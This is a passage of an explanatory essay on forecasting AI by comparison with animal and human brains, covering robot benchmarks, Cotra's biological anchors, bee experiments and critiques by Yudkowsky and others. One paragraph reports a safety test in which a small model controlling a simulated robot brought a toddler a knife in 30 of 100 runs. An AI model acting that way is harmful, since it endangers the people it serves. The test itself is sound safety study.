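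The tests fell into ten categories, and *Articulated Animal AI* (2024) calls the results disappointing. Even the best agents did significantly worse than a child in seven categories. The exceptions were plain food retrieval, numerosity (judging quantities) and internal modelling, which includes finding food after the lights go out.

The comparison with children came from a later experiment, in which 59 children aged six to ten played 40 of the tasks, four from each category. Children and agents did about equally well at basic navigation. The children were much better at detours and at working out where hidden food was. Both groups did badly at using tools.

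*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same 40 tasks. Each model got a description of the environment and the possible actions, and made three attempts at every task. The models completed some tasks without special training, but the children outperformed them. These models are now several generations old, so the result is a poor guide to how late-2026 models would score.

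The tests are a good measure of whether a program can cope with a problem it hasn't practised, but even a perfect score wouldn't make the program mouse-level. The agent slides around a flat floor and turns. It has no paws to control, no predators to avoid, and no need to survive between tests. The scores also compare programs with children rather than with mice, which never played the game.

### Robots at the end of 2026

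The newest language models can do much more with a robot body. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a November 2026 test in which models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model got five practice runs and could save notes and code. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details. This is one of the closest things yet to Moravec's mouselike robot, which was also supposed to improve with practice, although here the model learns by saving notes and code.

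OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without disturbing a package on the way. GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. The models did much worse at household chores. Together they got five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no episode ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

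Results on physical robots are lower. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a company that evaluates robot software, reports that the best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in model use. But progress has been very fast since September 2026. On five benchmarks that the company has followed since January 2025, the best system could complete 17% of the tasks in at least four out of five tries in August 2025, 25% a year later and 43% by November 2026. If the pace of the last three months held for another year, the best system would finish about nine in ten of the hardest tasks, but three months is a short period to extrapolate from. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter.

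Google DeepMind develops models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced its most capable one on 10 November. In a proof-of-concept trial on two Mercedes-Benz production lines, in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in the right containers with 96% success, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google didn't disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long it worked or how fast the line ran.

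If the 96% applies to single brackets, a robot that handled one a minute would make a mistake about every 25 minutes. Moravec's customers wanted six months without a serious mistake. A misplaced bracket may not be serious, but ordinary warehouse robots already make fewer mistakes. Rivière and Denain learned from interviews with roboticists that warehouse picking robots succeed over 99% of the time, possibly 99.9%.

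Robots' household skills are improving from a low base. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives success rates for the previous model, released in July 2026. Controlling a humanoid with dexterous hands, that model unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts, screwed in a light bulb in 36%, and tied a trash bag in 44%. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports Google's comparison of the new model with an earlier baseline. Success rose from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox lid and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

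### Why the hardware wasn't enough

Cheap computers have matched Moravec's mouse level since 2015, which is longer than the decade he thought techniques took to reach the market. By his own test, any mouse skill that robots still lack therefore counts against his forecast. The language models that control robots use far more computing power. One Nvidia H100 chip performs about 2 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second, some 20 times what Moravec thought a human brain needs, and these models run on many such chips.

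Compared with a mouse, robots most clearly lack the ability to handle unfamiliar and floppy things reliably and to learn something new in a few tries. They also have trouble noticing what is happening around them. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models in everyday situations, first described in text and then with a simulated robot to control. The models nearly always behaved safely in text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. The smallest model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs with the robot.

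Robots' physical limits explain fewer of these failures than one might expect. Companies usually train a robot for a chore by having a person steer it through the motions by remote control. If the person can do the chore that way, the robot's arms, hands and cameras are good enough for it. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who devised a set of difficult chores for humanoids, had thought that turning a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he says he "wildly underestimated" robots that rely on cameras. The company Physical Intelligence had completed those tasks without force sensing by training on more demonstrations.

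Bodies do limit how long a robot can run. The best four-legged robots last about two hours on a charge, according to Rivière and Denain, and flying drones are similarly limited. A bee can refuel from the flowers it visits. Limited running time would matter a great deal for a robot that had to live as an animal does, but much less for one that tidies a bedroom next to a power socket.

A shortage of data explains more. Language models learned from internet text, but nothing comparable exists for movement, so people have to record the data. A single skill can take hundreds of demonstrations. More varied data helps. Physical Intelligence trained a tidying robot on data from about 104 homes, and it did nearly as well in unfamiliar homes as a version trained in those homes. But Rivière and Denain found that most demonstrations of robots show one tuned for a single task in a single setting, and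 they consider this failure to transfer skills the main bottleneck.

Needing so much data is a weakness of the algorithms. A robot that learned a kitchen as quickly as a mouse learns a labyrinth might need only a few demonstrations. Performance also depends on how the software connects to the body. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that has already learned to move. This division of labour is not a sign of failure, because an animal's brain also leaves much of its walking to lower circuits.

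Robots have recently learned one object-handling skill after another through more training and better models, which makes it less likely that computers lack some basic ability that brains use to handle objects. It is now more plausible that they lack the ability to learn from a few tries in a place nobody has prepared for them.

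## Compute forecasts anchored to brains, 2020 to 2022

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated when people could afford a computer fast enough to run a program as capable as a brain, but neither estimated how much computation it would take to find that program. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), tried to estimate this in *Draft report on AI timelines*. Cotra released more than 200 pages of analysis and a computer model, and warned that many of the numbers weren't settled. Even so, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) cites a survey in which people based their AI timelines on Cotra's work more often than on anything except their own reasoning.

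Cotra was forecasting *transformative AI*, software that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her concrete test was an economy that doubles every two and a half years instead of about every 25. She asked when an AI project could first afford to train a single model that would have this effect once people ran many copies of it. A program that could do any remote job as well and as cheaply as a person would be enough.

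Her method has four steps:

1. Estimate how many operations per second the human brain performs.
2. Decide how much larger or smaller than the brain a transformative model would have to be.
3. Estimate the total number of operations needed to train the model with the methods of 2020. Do this in several ways, and weight the answers by how plausible they are.
4. Project the price of computing, the efficiency of algorithms and the budgets of AI projects, and find the year in which a project can afford the training.

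Cotra called the biological quantities in the calculation "anchors", so people usually call the whole method "biological anchors" or "bio anchors".

### The brain's speed and the model's size

The brain estimate came from her colleague Joseph Carlsmith, who concluded in 2020 that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s would probably match what the human brain does. His central figure of 10^15 is a hundred times Moravec's 1988 estimate, ten times the 10^14 Moravec used from the late 1990s, and a twentieth of the figure Kurzweil published in 2001.

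Cotra explained the central figure in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on his podcast AXRP. A synapse fires about once a second, and each firing does the work of one to ten FLOP. With 100 trillion synapses and ten FLOP per firing, the total is 10^15 FLOP/s. Neurons also do some processing, but the brain has about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so this processing would dominate the total only if a neuron did more than a thousand times as much work as a synapse. Cotra said that people who reject the figure mostly feel that such an impressive organ must do more computation than this. Carlsmith had looked for where the extra computation might happen and found most of the possibilities implausible.

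Carlsmith's range is wide because each input is uncertain. He used ranges of 0.1 to 1 firings per second at each synapse, 1 to 100 FLOP for each firing, and 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s to compute when each neuron fires. Kurzweil's figure of 200 calculations per second at every connection is above the top of Carlsmith's range for a synapse.

Cotra then assumed that a transformative model would need 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times the brain's computing power. She divided the brain's figure by ten because the model wouldn't have to do everything a brain does, then multiplied by about a hundred because human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's. An eye, for example, has higher resolution than a camera, is smaller and takes fewer resources to make. Solar panels convert sunlight into energy more efficiently than leaves do, but they take far more resources to produce. These examples make an upward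 adjustment reasonable but don't determine its size.

### Six estimates of training compute

Most of Cotra's forecast depends on the cost of training a neural network of that size. Training sets a network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it does, and a network with more parameters needs more examples to learn from. Cotra extrapolated from existing networks to estimate how many examples a brain-sized one would need. The calculation is then:

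training compute = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much information as a person does in one second. For a language model, this is the time it takes to process three or four words.

Cotra called the number of subjective seconds per example the *effective horizon length*. It is how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A language model's predictions can be checked after every word, but a program that plays StarCraft may have to finish a ten-minute game first, and an animal might live for years before it reproduces or fails to. If each example takes a thousand times as long, training takes a thousand times as much compute.

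Nobody knew what horizon a transformative model would need, so Cotra used three ranges. She expected horizons to lengthen as AI took on more realistic work. In 2015, researchers gave Atari-playing programs a horizon of about seven seconds, and by 2020 programs for StarCraft and Dota had horizons of five to ten minutes. But a model may not need long examples to learn a long task. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, points out in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) that a model trained only to write the next sentence of an essay could write a whole essay by repeating that step. He reports that the technical reviewers found this part of the analysis the most contentious.

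The table gives the medians and weights from Epoch AI's summary of the report.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | what a human brain computes from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | brain-sized network, 1 second to 17 minutes per example | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | brain-sized network with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
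| Medium horizon | brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 12 days per example | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | brain-sized network, 12 days to 32 years per example | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | what nervous systems computed over evolutionary history | 10^41 | 10% |
| None | every anchor is far too low | – | 10% |

Cotra had to adjust the lifetime anchor heavily. A brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds, performs only 10^24 FLOP. Google used 2.5 times as much to train its language model PaLM in 2022, and PaLM didn't transform the economy. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor the lowest weight because machine learning systems had always needed more practice than people to learn a task. She also reasoned that if a transformative model cost a million dollars to train, somebody would already have trained one. She was unsure whether that would also be true at $30 billion.

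The genome anchor is a compromise between anchoring to a single lifetime and anchoring to the whole of evolution. The genome contains instructions for building a brain that can learn, so training may only have to find a set of instructions of that size. Cotra gave this anchor a low weight because nobody was building successful models that way.

She called the weights the most subjective part of the exercise. Giving all six anchors equal weight hardly changed the median date but did change the chance of transformative AI within five or ten years, which mattered most to Open Philanthropy's decisions. The full estimate of training compute spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

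### Why the evolution anchor counts worms

The evolution anchor is meant to be a very cautious estimate. Evolution produced human intelligence by blind trial and error, so engineers who could afford as much computation as evolution used should be able to do at least as well. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes Cotra's calculation from the report. She multiplied the time since the first neurons by the number of animals alive at any moment and the computing rate of each:

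10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

The animals in this calculation are mostly nematodes, tiny worms such as *C. elegans*. Cotra estimated that 10^20 to 10^22 of them are alive at any time. At 10^4 FLOP/s each, 10^21 nematodes perform 10^25 FLOP per second. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform slightly less, 7 × 10^24. But people did not exist for nearly all of evolutionary history, and at first there were only a few. Tiny animals were probably always about as numerous as they are now. Cotra therefore treated the average ancestor as an animal with a nematode's nervous system.

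Her rate for a nematode looks low compared with Carlsmith's estimates. At 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron, the middle of his range for a neuron's own processing, a nematode with 300 neurons would need 3 × 10^6 FLOP/s. This would raise the anchor to about 3 × 10^43 FLOP.

Sempere objects that the calculation leaves out the world the animals lived in. Neurons respond to what an animal senses, so anyone who reran evolution would also have to simulate the surroundings. The extra computation depends on how detailed those surroundings must be. A world like the one in the video game Minecraft takes about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, or 5 × 10^27 FLOP over the whole of evolution, which is negligible next to Cotra's 10^41. At the other extreme, Ahuja and Schmidt report an estimate of 10^60 FLOP for simulating every molecule on Earth. They also calculated upper limits of 2 × 10^40 to 6 × 10^40 FLOP from the sunlight reaching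 the Earth and how efficiently living things turn energy into computation. Those limits are close to Cotra's figure, though the agreement may be partly luck, since each method depends on very rough conversions.

### From training compute to a date

Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. She expected better algorithms to halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, but later studies found faster progress. She also projected that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country.

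While all three trends continue, the effective compute that the largest project can afford grows about 8,000-fold per decade. The short-horizon and long-horizon medians differ by a factor of 100,000, but at that rate their dates are only about 13 years apart. An estimate spanning 22 orders of magnitude can therefore give a median within a few decades. The limits on each trend matter more for the anchors that require the most compute. According to Karnofsky, the evolution anchor gives only about a 50% chance even in 2100.

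Combining the anchors gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid implying too much precision. She thought the model overstated the chances in the near term, because it ignored obstacles such as regulation, and understated them in the long term, because researchers would find other approaches. In his retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander no longer finds a date in the 2050s plausible.

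### Testing the method on bees

In the interview with Filan, Cotra mentioned the idea that AI might learn to do everything a bee can do, then a fish, a bird and a primate. She treated this as one of several possible orders, along with AI developing like a child or automating one job after another, and did not claim that AI would follow any of them. She preferred to forecast from computation because people disagree so much about how to measure such progress.

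Cotra used animals to check her conversion between brains and models. If the conversion is roughly right, a model that uses as much compute as an animal's brain should perform about as well as the animal on similar tasks. She claimed that computer vision passed this test, because vision models were about as capable as bees at visual tasks and used a similar amount of compute.

Karnofsky extended the comparison to mice. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters. If a parameter corresponds to a synapse, GPT-3 was somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain, which he took to have about a trillion synapses, and less than 1% of the size of a human brain. Large models before 2020 were closer in size to a honeybee's brain. But the mouse neocortex, the part of the brain that most resembles the human cortex, has about 89 billion synapses by the count given earlier, so GPT-3 was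 already about twice its size. GPT-3's ability is also hard to compare with a mouse's because GPT-3 wrote essays.

In *How does bee learning compare with machine learning?* (2021), Eleni Shor tested Cotra's claim about bees during an internship at Open Philanthropy. Shor needed a task that both bees and machines had attempted, and chose few-shot image classification, or sorting pictures into categories after seeing very few examples of each. This is one of the hardest visual tasks bees have managed, and it roughly measures the ability to learn new tasks quickly, which a transformative model would need.

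The bee results came from an experiment that Zhang and colleagues published in 2004. A bee entered a maze with three chambers and saw a sample picture at the end of the first one. It flew through a small hole into the second, where a transparent wall let it see four pictures at the back of the third. Each picture had a tube beside it, and only the tube beside the matching picture led to sugar water. The researchers kept moving the correct picture so that the bees couldn't memorise its position. They also ran trials in which all four pictures matched the sample, to check that the bees weren't finding the sugar by smell.

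For three days the bees practised finding the picture identical to the sample, and each earned about 80 rewards. The researchers then changed the test so that the correct answer was a different picture from the same category as the sample. The categories were star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems and landscapes. The bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, against 25% by chance, without any training in matching categories. They had done no better at matching identical pictures. Shor suspected that poor eyesight was holding them back, since from the second chamber a bee would have seen each picture at a resolution of about 20 by 20 pixels.

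Shor compared the bees with a 2019 neural network by Lee and colleagues that classified images of 32 by 32 pixels after seeing one example of each category. It scored 72.8% with five categories to choose from. Shor estimated that the bees' 60% with four choices was equivalent to about 55% with five. Other networks scored up to about 90%, but Shor used the weakest one on the list because its score was closest to the bees'.

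Shor then estimated how much computation the network and the bee each needed to classify one picture. The network needed about 2 × 10^7 FLOP, a figure Shor scaled down from the known computation of a similar but larger network. Using the middle of each of Carlsmith's ranges, Shor estimated that the bee's billion synapses need about 3 × 10^9 FLOP/s and its million neurons about 10^10 FLOP/s. About a third of the neurons are in the mushroom bodies, the brain region most involved in learning, which leaves about 4 × 10^9 FLOP/s for the task. Shor assumed that a bee took five seconds to choose, giving 2 × 10^10 FLOP. By these estimates, the network did a similar job with about 1,000 times less computation.

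That number is very uncertain. The same calculation using the ends of Carlsmith's ranges gives ratios from about 17 to 90,000, and Shor chose the five seconds "somewhat arbitrarily". But every ratio in that range favours the network.

If a transformative model could be 1,000 times more efficient than a human brain, as the network was relative to the bee's, it would need only 10^10 to 10^14 FLOP/s. Entering this range in Cotra's model moved its median forecast from about 2050 to 2035. The shift is large because a smaller model also has fewer parameters and so needs fewer training examples. Shor advised a much smaller change, to about 2045, and took the result as mild support for Cotra's method, because a gap of 1,000 was large but not far beyond the uncertainty in the brain estimate itself. A much larger gap would have cast doubt on comparing brains with models.

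Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the comparison was unfair to the bees. Bees also use their eyes for many other things, such as judging depth and detecting movement, while the network only had to classify images. Bees could probably also cope with a wider variety of pictures. And a bee might recognise 90% of the pictures but fly to the correct tube only 60% of the time, because it sometimes felt like doing something else. Shah guessed that a fair comparison would reduce the factor of 1,000 to about 20, because a transformative model would need a much broader understanding of the world than an image classifier does. This also gave a median of about 2045.

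Shah's correction is sensible, though he admitted that the factor of 20 is a guess. Another commenter suggested the more revealing test of how much of a bee's behaviour engineers could reproduce by combining several machine learning programs in a drone. By that standard machines were well behind, since even in 2026 no drone can forage as a bee does. Shor had matched one of a bee's skills, so the result is much better evidence of how much compute picture classification takes than of whether AI had reached bee level.

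### Counting computation over a lifetime of learning

Shor's comparison covers only the computation used for a single choice and, as a commenter pointed out, leaves out the computation that went into training the network. In 2022 Jacob Cannell, a LessWrong writer, proposed ranking animals and AI systems by the total computation each performs while learning. A bee's small brain has only weeks to learn, while a human's much larger brain learns for decades. A neural network's place in the ranking depends on its training compute.

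A bee's brain running at 1.3 × 10^10 FLOP/s performs about 5 × 10^16 FLOP in a six-week life. A human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP by the age of 30. PaLM's training took 2.5 × 10^24, so by raw computation it had already passed an adult human. Ranking AI this way makes it look close to human level much sooner than Cotra's middle anchors do, because the ranking assumes that a machine can learn about as much from each operation as a brain can.

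Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked whether AI at the time was as impressive as a bee or a raven. The question is hard to answer because the systems' abilities were so uneven. PaLM could explain jokes, which no raven can do, but it couldn't find food or get around an unfamiliar place. Cannell's measure puts every system on one scale, which works only if systems with the same total have roughly comparable abilities. It also leaves out what animals inherit. A bee hatches with a brain that evolution has prepared for flying and foraging, but its 5 × 10^16 FLOP doesn't include that preparation.

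### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the whole approach was unsound. He wrote the argument as a series of invented conversations with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. It comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The computing power needed to build human-level AI depends on how much people know about building it, and falls as they learn more.
2. Brains and machines use computation in such different ways that the amount a brain uses cannot show how much a machine will need at any given level of knowledge.
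3. To date AI, a forecaster would need to know how fast this knowledge will grow and how much computing power each level of it requires, and nobody can plot either curve.
4. So an estimate of the brain's computation cannot date AI, however carefully somebody makes it.

Yudkowsky used energy as an analogy to argue that brains and AI use computation differently. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy differently. He thought that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we know less about how either one turns computation into intelligence. What we do know suggests large differences. Neurons are slow and noisy but compensate by working in parallel, while a chip can perform billions of precise steps one after another.

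Yudkowsky's main example of the method failing was Moravec. But the 2010 date Yudkowsky criticised was only for expensive hardware, so *Mind Children* isn't the clear failure he describes. It still illustrates the underlying problem, because Moravec couldn't have known in 1988 that AI would come to depend on a training phase that can use many orders of magnitude more computation than running the finished system for a second. Cotra accounted for training, but Yudkowsky expected researchers to change methods again in ways that her calculation couldn't include.

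Cotra's model does allow for growing knowledge by assuming that algorithms become twice as efficient every two to three years. Yudkowsky pointed out that at this rate, algorithms improved about 50-fold between 2006 and 2021, so somebody using only the techniques of 2006 should be able to match any AI system of 2021 with about 50 times the computing power. He found this absurd, because researchers in 2006 couldn't yet train networks with many layers and had no good way to turn extra computing power into better results. This is the strongest part of his argument, because new methods can do things that older methods couldn't do with any feasible amount of computing power, and a steady rate of improvement doesn't account for this.

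He was also suspicious of the date because the median of 2050 was 30 years away in 2020. Charles Platt, who had interviewed Moravec for Wired, had joked much earlier that forecasts always put AI 30 years in the future. The match proves little, since a good method could also give 30 years.

Yudkowsky thought that AI would probably arrive well before 2050, though he avoided giving a date. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, notes that Yudkowsky offered few numbers apart from a half-serious bet with the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds on 2030. Yudkowsky suggested that people who insisted on using biology treat the computation used by all of evolution and that used by a single brain as two ends of a scale. The computation needed to build AI should fall from the first toward the second as knowledge grows. Gradient descent, which trains neural networks by adjusting their parameters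 in small steps, had already reduced it by about ten orders of magnitude. He still considered both numbers bad guides to timing.

### Limits instead of dates

One reply to the energy comparison is that computation has predicted progress in AI much better than power consumption has. Epoch AI points out that many of deep learning's successful algorithms were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had more computing power. Larger training runs had also improved models in fairly regular ways. This evidence from neural networks supports forecasting from computation, but it doesn't show that a brain's computing rate is the right benchmark.

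Others defended Cotra's model as a framework. A reviewer on LessWrong compared it to a climate model, which scientists can keep improving, and argued that it makes very few assumptions. Someone who thinks that data will limit AI progress can enter a higher training requirement and a slower rate of improvement. This flexibility is useful because it shows exactly where two forecasters disagree, but it doesn't resolve Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody knows the right numbers to enter.

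In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but defended the method as a way to set limits on AI timelines. He argued that computing power would probably grow during this century from too little to run a brain-sized model to enough for even very cautious estimates of what training requires. If anything else was still missing by then, researchers would have decades and strong incentives to find it. He suspected that Cotra's dates were more likely to be too late than too early.

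Yudkowsky's first premise supports this defence. If the required computation only falls as people learn more, then a method that would work today sets an upper limit on it, and better methods can only bring the date forward. In his invented conversation, Open Philanthropy made much the same point, and he conceded that it had some merit. He answered that a brain-sized network trained with the methods of 2020 might not work at all. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT-3 would stop improving at "not very far beyond the GPT-3 level".

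So the disagreement is about which upper limit to trust. Sempere has doubts about the number, but he accepts that rerunning evolution would have a high chance of producing something as intelligent as a person. However, that limit requires so much compute that it hardly constrains the date. A limit near 2050 also assumes that gradient descent can turn a brain-sized network into something about as capable as a person. Researchers could test that assumption by training larger networks, but not by counting neurons or synapses.

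## Language models and the expected order from animal to human

Most animal-level forecasts assume that machines will gain animal skills first and human reasoning last, but language models have not followed this order. Cotra's method estimates when transformative AI will arrive without assuming which abilities machines will gain first.

### Who expected animals before people

In a 2018 interview, the physicist Michio Kaku said that simple human tasks were far beyond robots, but that over the decades robots would become as smart as a mouse, then a rat, a cat, a dog and a monkey (Creighton, *Powerful predictions for the future from a leading physicist*). By then, "near the end of the century", they might be dangerous and even replace people. He was more worried about military drones that might soon have permission to kill any human shape they recognised.

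Kaku gave no dates for the stages and no way to tell when a robot had reached one. The blogger Dan Luu rated only 3% of Kaku's older predictions as accurate. But Luu grades harshly, and he gave Kurzweil 7%, far less than Armstrong's volunteers gave a different list of Kurzweil's predictions. Kaku's order matters mainly because it is reassuring. If machines have to pass through the mouse, cat and dog stages, nobody needs to fear human-level AI while robots are still clumsier than a mouse.

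Moravec's schedule was similar, with abstract reasoning in the last of his four generations. Rodney Brooks, who built insect-like robots, took a different view. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions that he has promised to review every year until 2050. For most of them he gave only the earliest year in which something could happen, so a prediction of "no earlier than 2030" is wrong only if the event happens before 2030.

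| Machine | Brooks's date in 2018 | His verdict by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A conversational agent with long-term context that doesn't fall into obvious patterns | laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023, in use in 2025 | too optimistic, only half achieved |
| An AI with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | no earlier than 2030 | still open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | no earlier than 2048 | still open |
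| A robot that understands its own existence, or that of humans, as a six-year-old understands humans | not before 2050 | still open |

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) repeats his original comment that dog-level AI is much harder to achieve than most people imagine. In his latest update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (mid-2026), he did not change his predicted dates for AI at the level of a mouse, a dog or a six-year-old.

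Brooks uses "an ongoing existence" to mean that no day repeats another, whereas he says every day is a repeat for current AI systems. He thinks that even a good conversational agent would need a memory for events, and probably a model that keeps updating itself. He admits that he had no idea language models were coming, but he had still expected such an agent to be in use five years before a mouse-level system could arrive.

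Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has insisted more than anyone on the order from animal to human. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that AI would have to reach the level of a cat and a dog before that of a human. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reports that by 2025 he was advising researchers not to work on language models, and describes him as well known for arguing that such models can't reach cat level.

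LeCun has held to this position since. Brown University (2026) reports that in the spring he dismissed the industry's bet on language models reaching human-level intelligence as "complete BS". In July he said that no machine could do what a ten-year-old or even a house cat can, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. In his most recent statement, reported in Chinese on 30 November in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), he compares AI with a four-year-old child and says that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

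### Theorems before laundry

Ten days before that report, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the AI made by his employer, Anthropic, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach at first, but Claude outpaced him near the end. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the day after its release.

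In the same month, language models steering a simulated humanoid robot failed to get any laundry into a washing machine. Compared with Moravec's 1999 forecast, abstract reasoning has come about 14 years early, and the mouselike household robot is about six years late. A wrong estimate of the brain's computing power can't explain this, because it would have made both early or both late.

Moravec's schedule allowed for programs that reason well about one narrow subject, as Deep Blue did with chess. But current language models are broader, since they also write essays, hold conversations and produce working software.

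Kaku's prediction was about robots, which may still pass through something like his stages. But the prediction offers little reassurance, because a program that writes software can do harm through a computer without any of a monkey's skills.

### Which animal is GPT-3?

In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, Gwern asks where GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, fits among the lizard, mouse, monkey and human generations. The answer depends on the yardstick. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every parameter it uses. At 30 tokens a second, GPT-3 therefore needs:

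2 operations × 175 billion parameters × 30 tokens per second = 10^13 operations per second

By Moravec's estimates, a computer of that speed falls between monkey and human, with twice the power of his monkeylike robot and a tenth of a person's. By Kurzweil's method, which counts connections between neurons, it has about 70% of the power of a mouse.

Newer models don't necessarily rank higher. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026 for anyone to download, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. The same calculation gives 2 × 10^12 operations per second, a fifth of GPT-3's figure.

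| Yardstick | GPT-3 (2020) | Kimi K2.5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's 1999 schedule | between monkey and human | between mouse and monkey, close to a cat |
| Kurzweil's count of connections | slightly below a mouse | between a honeybee and a mouse |
| Total parameters, counted as synapses | twice a mouse's neocortex | 11 times a mouse's neocortex |

Kimi K2.5 is far better than GPT-3 at programming and mathematics, but it ranks lower by both measures of speed. The result also depends on the choice of 30 tokens a second. At ten times that speed, GPT-3 would reach 10^14 operations per second, Moravec's figure for a human brain, but its sentences would be no better.

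The labels fail because a network's abilities depend heavily on its training, which run-time compute leaves out. Training compute gives a different label, which also fails. GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10^23 operations, as many as a human brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs in ten years, but GPT-3 was nothing like a ten-year-old. Another reason to doubt such comparisons, given in Huxiu's article on Moravec, is that nobody describes people as having "super-mouse intelligence".

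### Moravec's paradox

Moravec himself gave the best-known reason to expect machines to reason before they can move about like animals. In *Mind Children* he observed that it is fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this *Moravec's paradox*. He explained that evolution has refined seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Seeing therefore feels easier than mathematics because the brain is much better at it.

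According to The New York Times, Brooks noticed in the 1980s that insects had little brainpower but were far more capable than his robots.

Moravec's schedule put reasoning last, although his paradox, that perception is harder for machines than reasoning, might lead one to expect it early. He thought reasoning had to build on a robot's knowledge of physical things. He was right about which skills are hard for machines, but language models became general without a robot, so he was wrong about which skills had to come first. Either the physical knowledge wasn't necessary or text supplied enough of it.

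The paradox also suggests that reasoning needs less computing power than it has proved to need. Moravec believed abstract thought seems difficult only because people are bad at it. But programs on the small computers of the 1960s never got beyond narrow subjects, and GPT-3, which reasoned poorly, already needed more computing power than he had forecast for a monkeylike robot.

Saying that evolution refined a skill doesn't explain how an animal inherits it. Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind neuroscience researcher, offers a possible explanation in a podcast interview with Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. He suspects that evolution gave the brain many objectives, for different areas and different stages of development, which together work like a curriculum. Language models, by contrast, mostly train on one simple objective, predicting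 the next token.

He draws on the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes, who divides the brain into a steering part with inborn responses and a learning part that includes the cortex. For example, the steering part makes a person flinch when something small and dark skitters toward them. The learning part learns to predict the flinch from everything else the person knows, so in time the words "there's a spider on your back" are enough to set it off, without evolution having needed to anticipate language.

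If Marblestone is right, a mouse learns in a few tries partly because its brain comes with detailed instructions about what to learn. Moravec's simple rewards and penalties would be far too crude to replace them. The theory fits the early life of mice, which open their eyes about two weeks after birth and stop needing their mother's milk about a week later, after very little time to learn from what they see. However, Marblestone calls the theory a hunch and says that scientists don't yet know which learning rule the cortex uses either.

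### Plenty of text, little physical data

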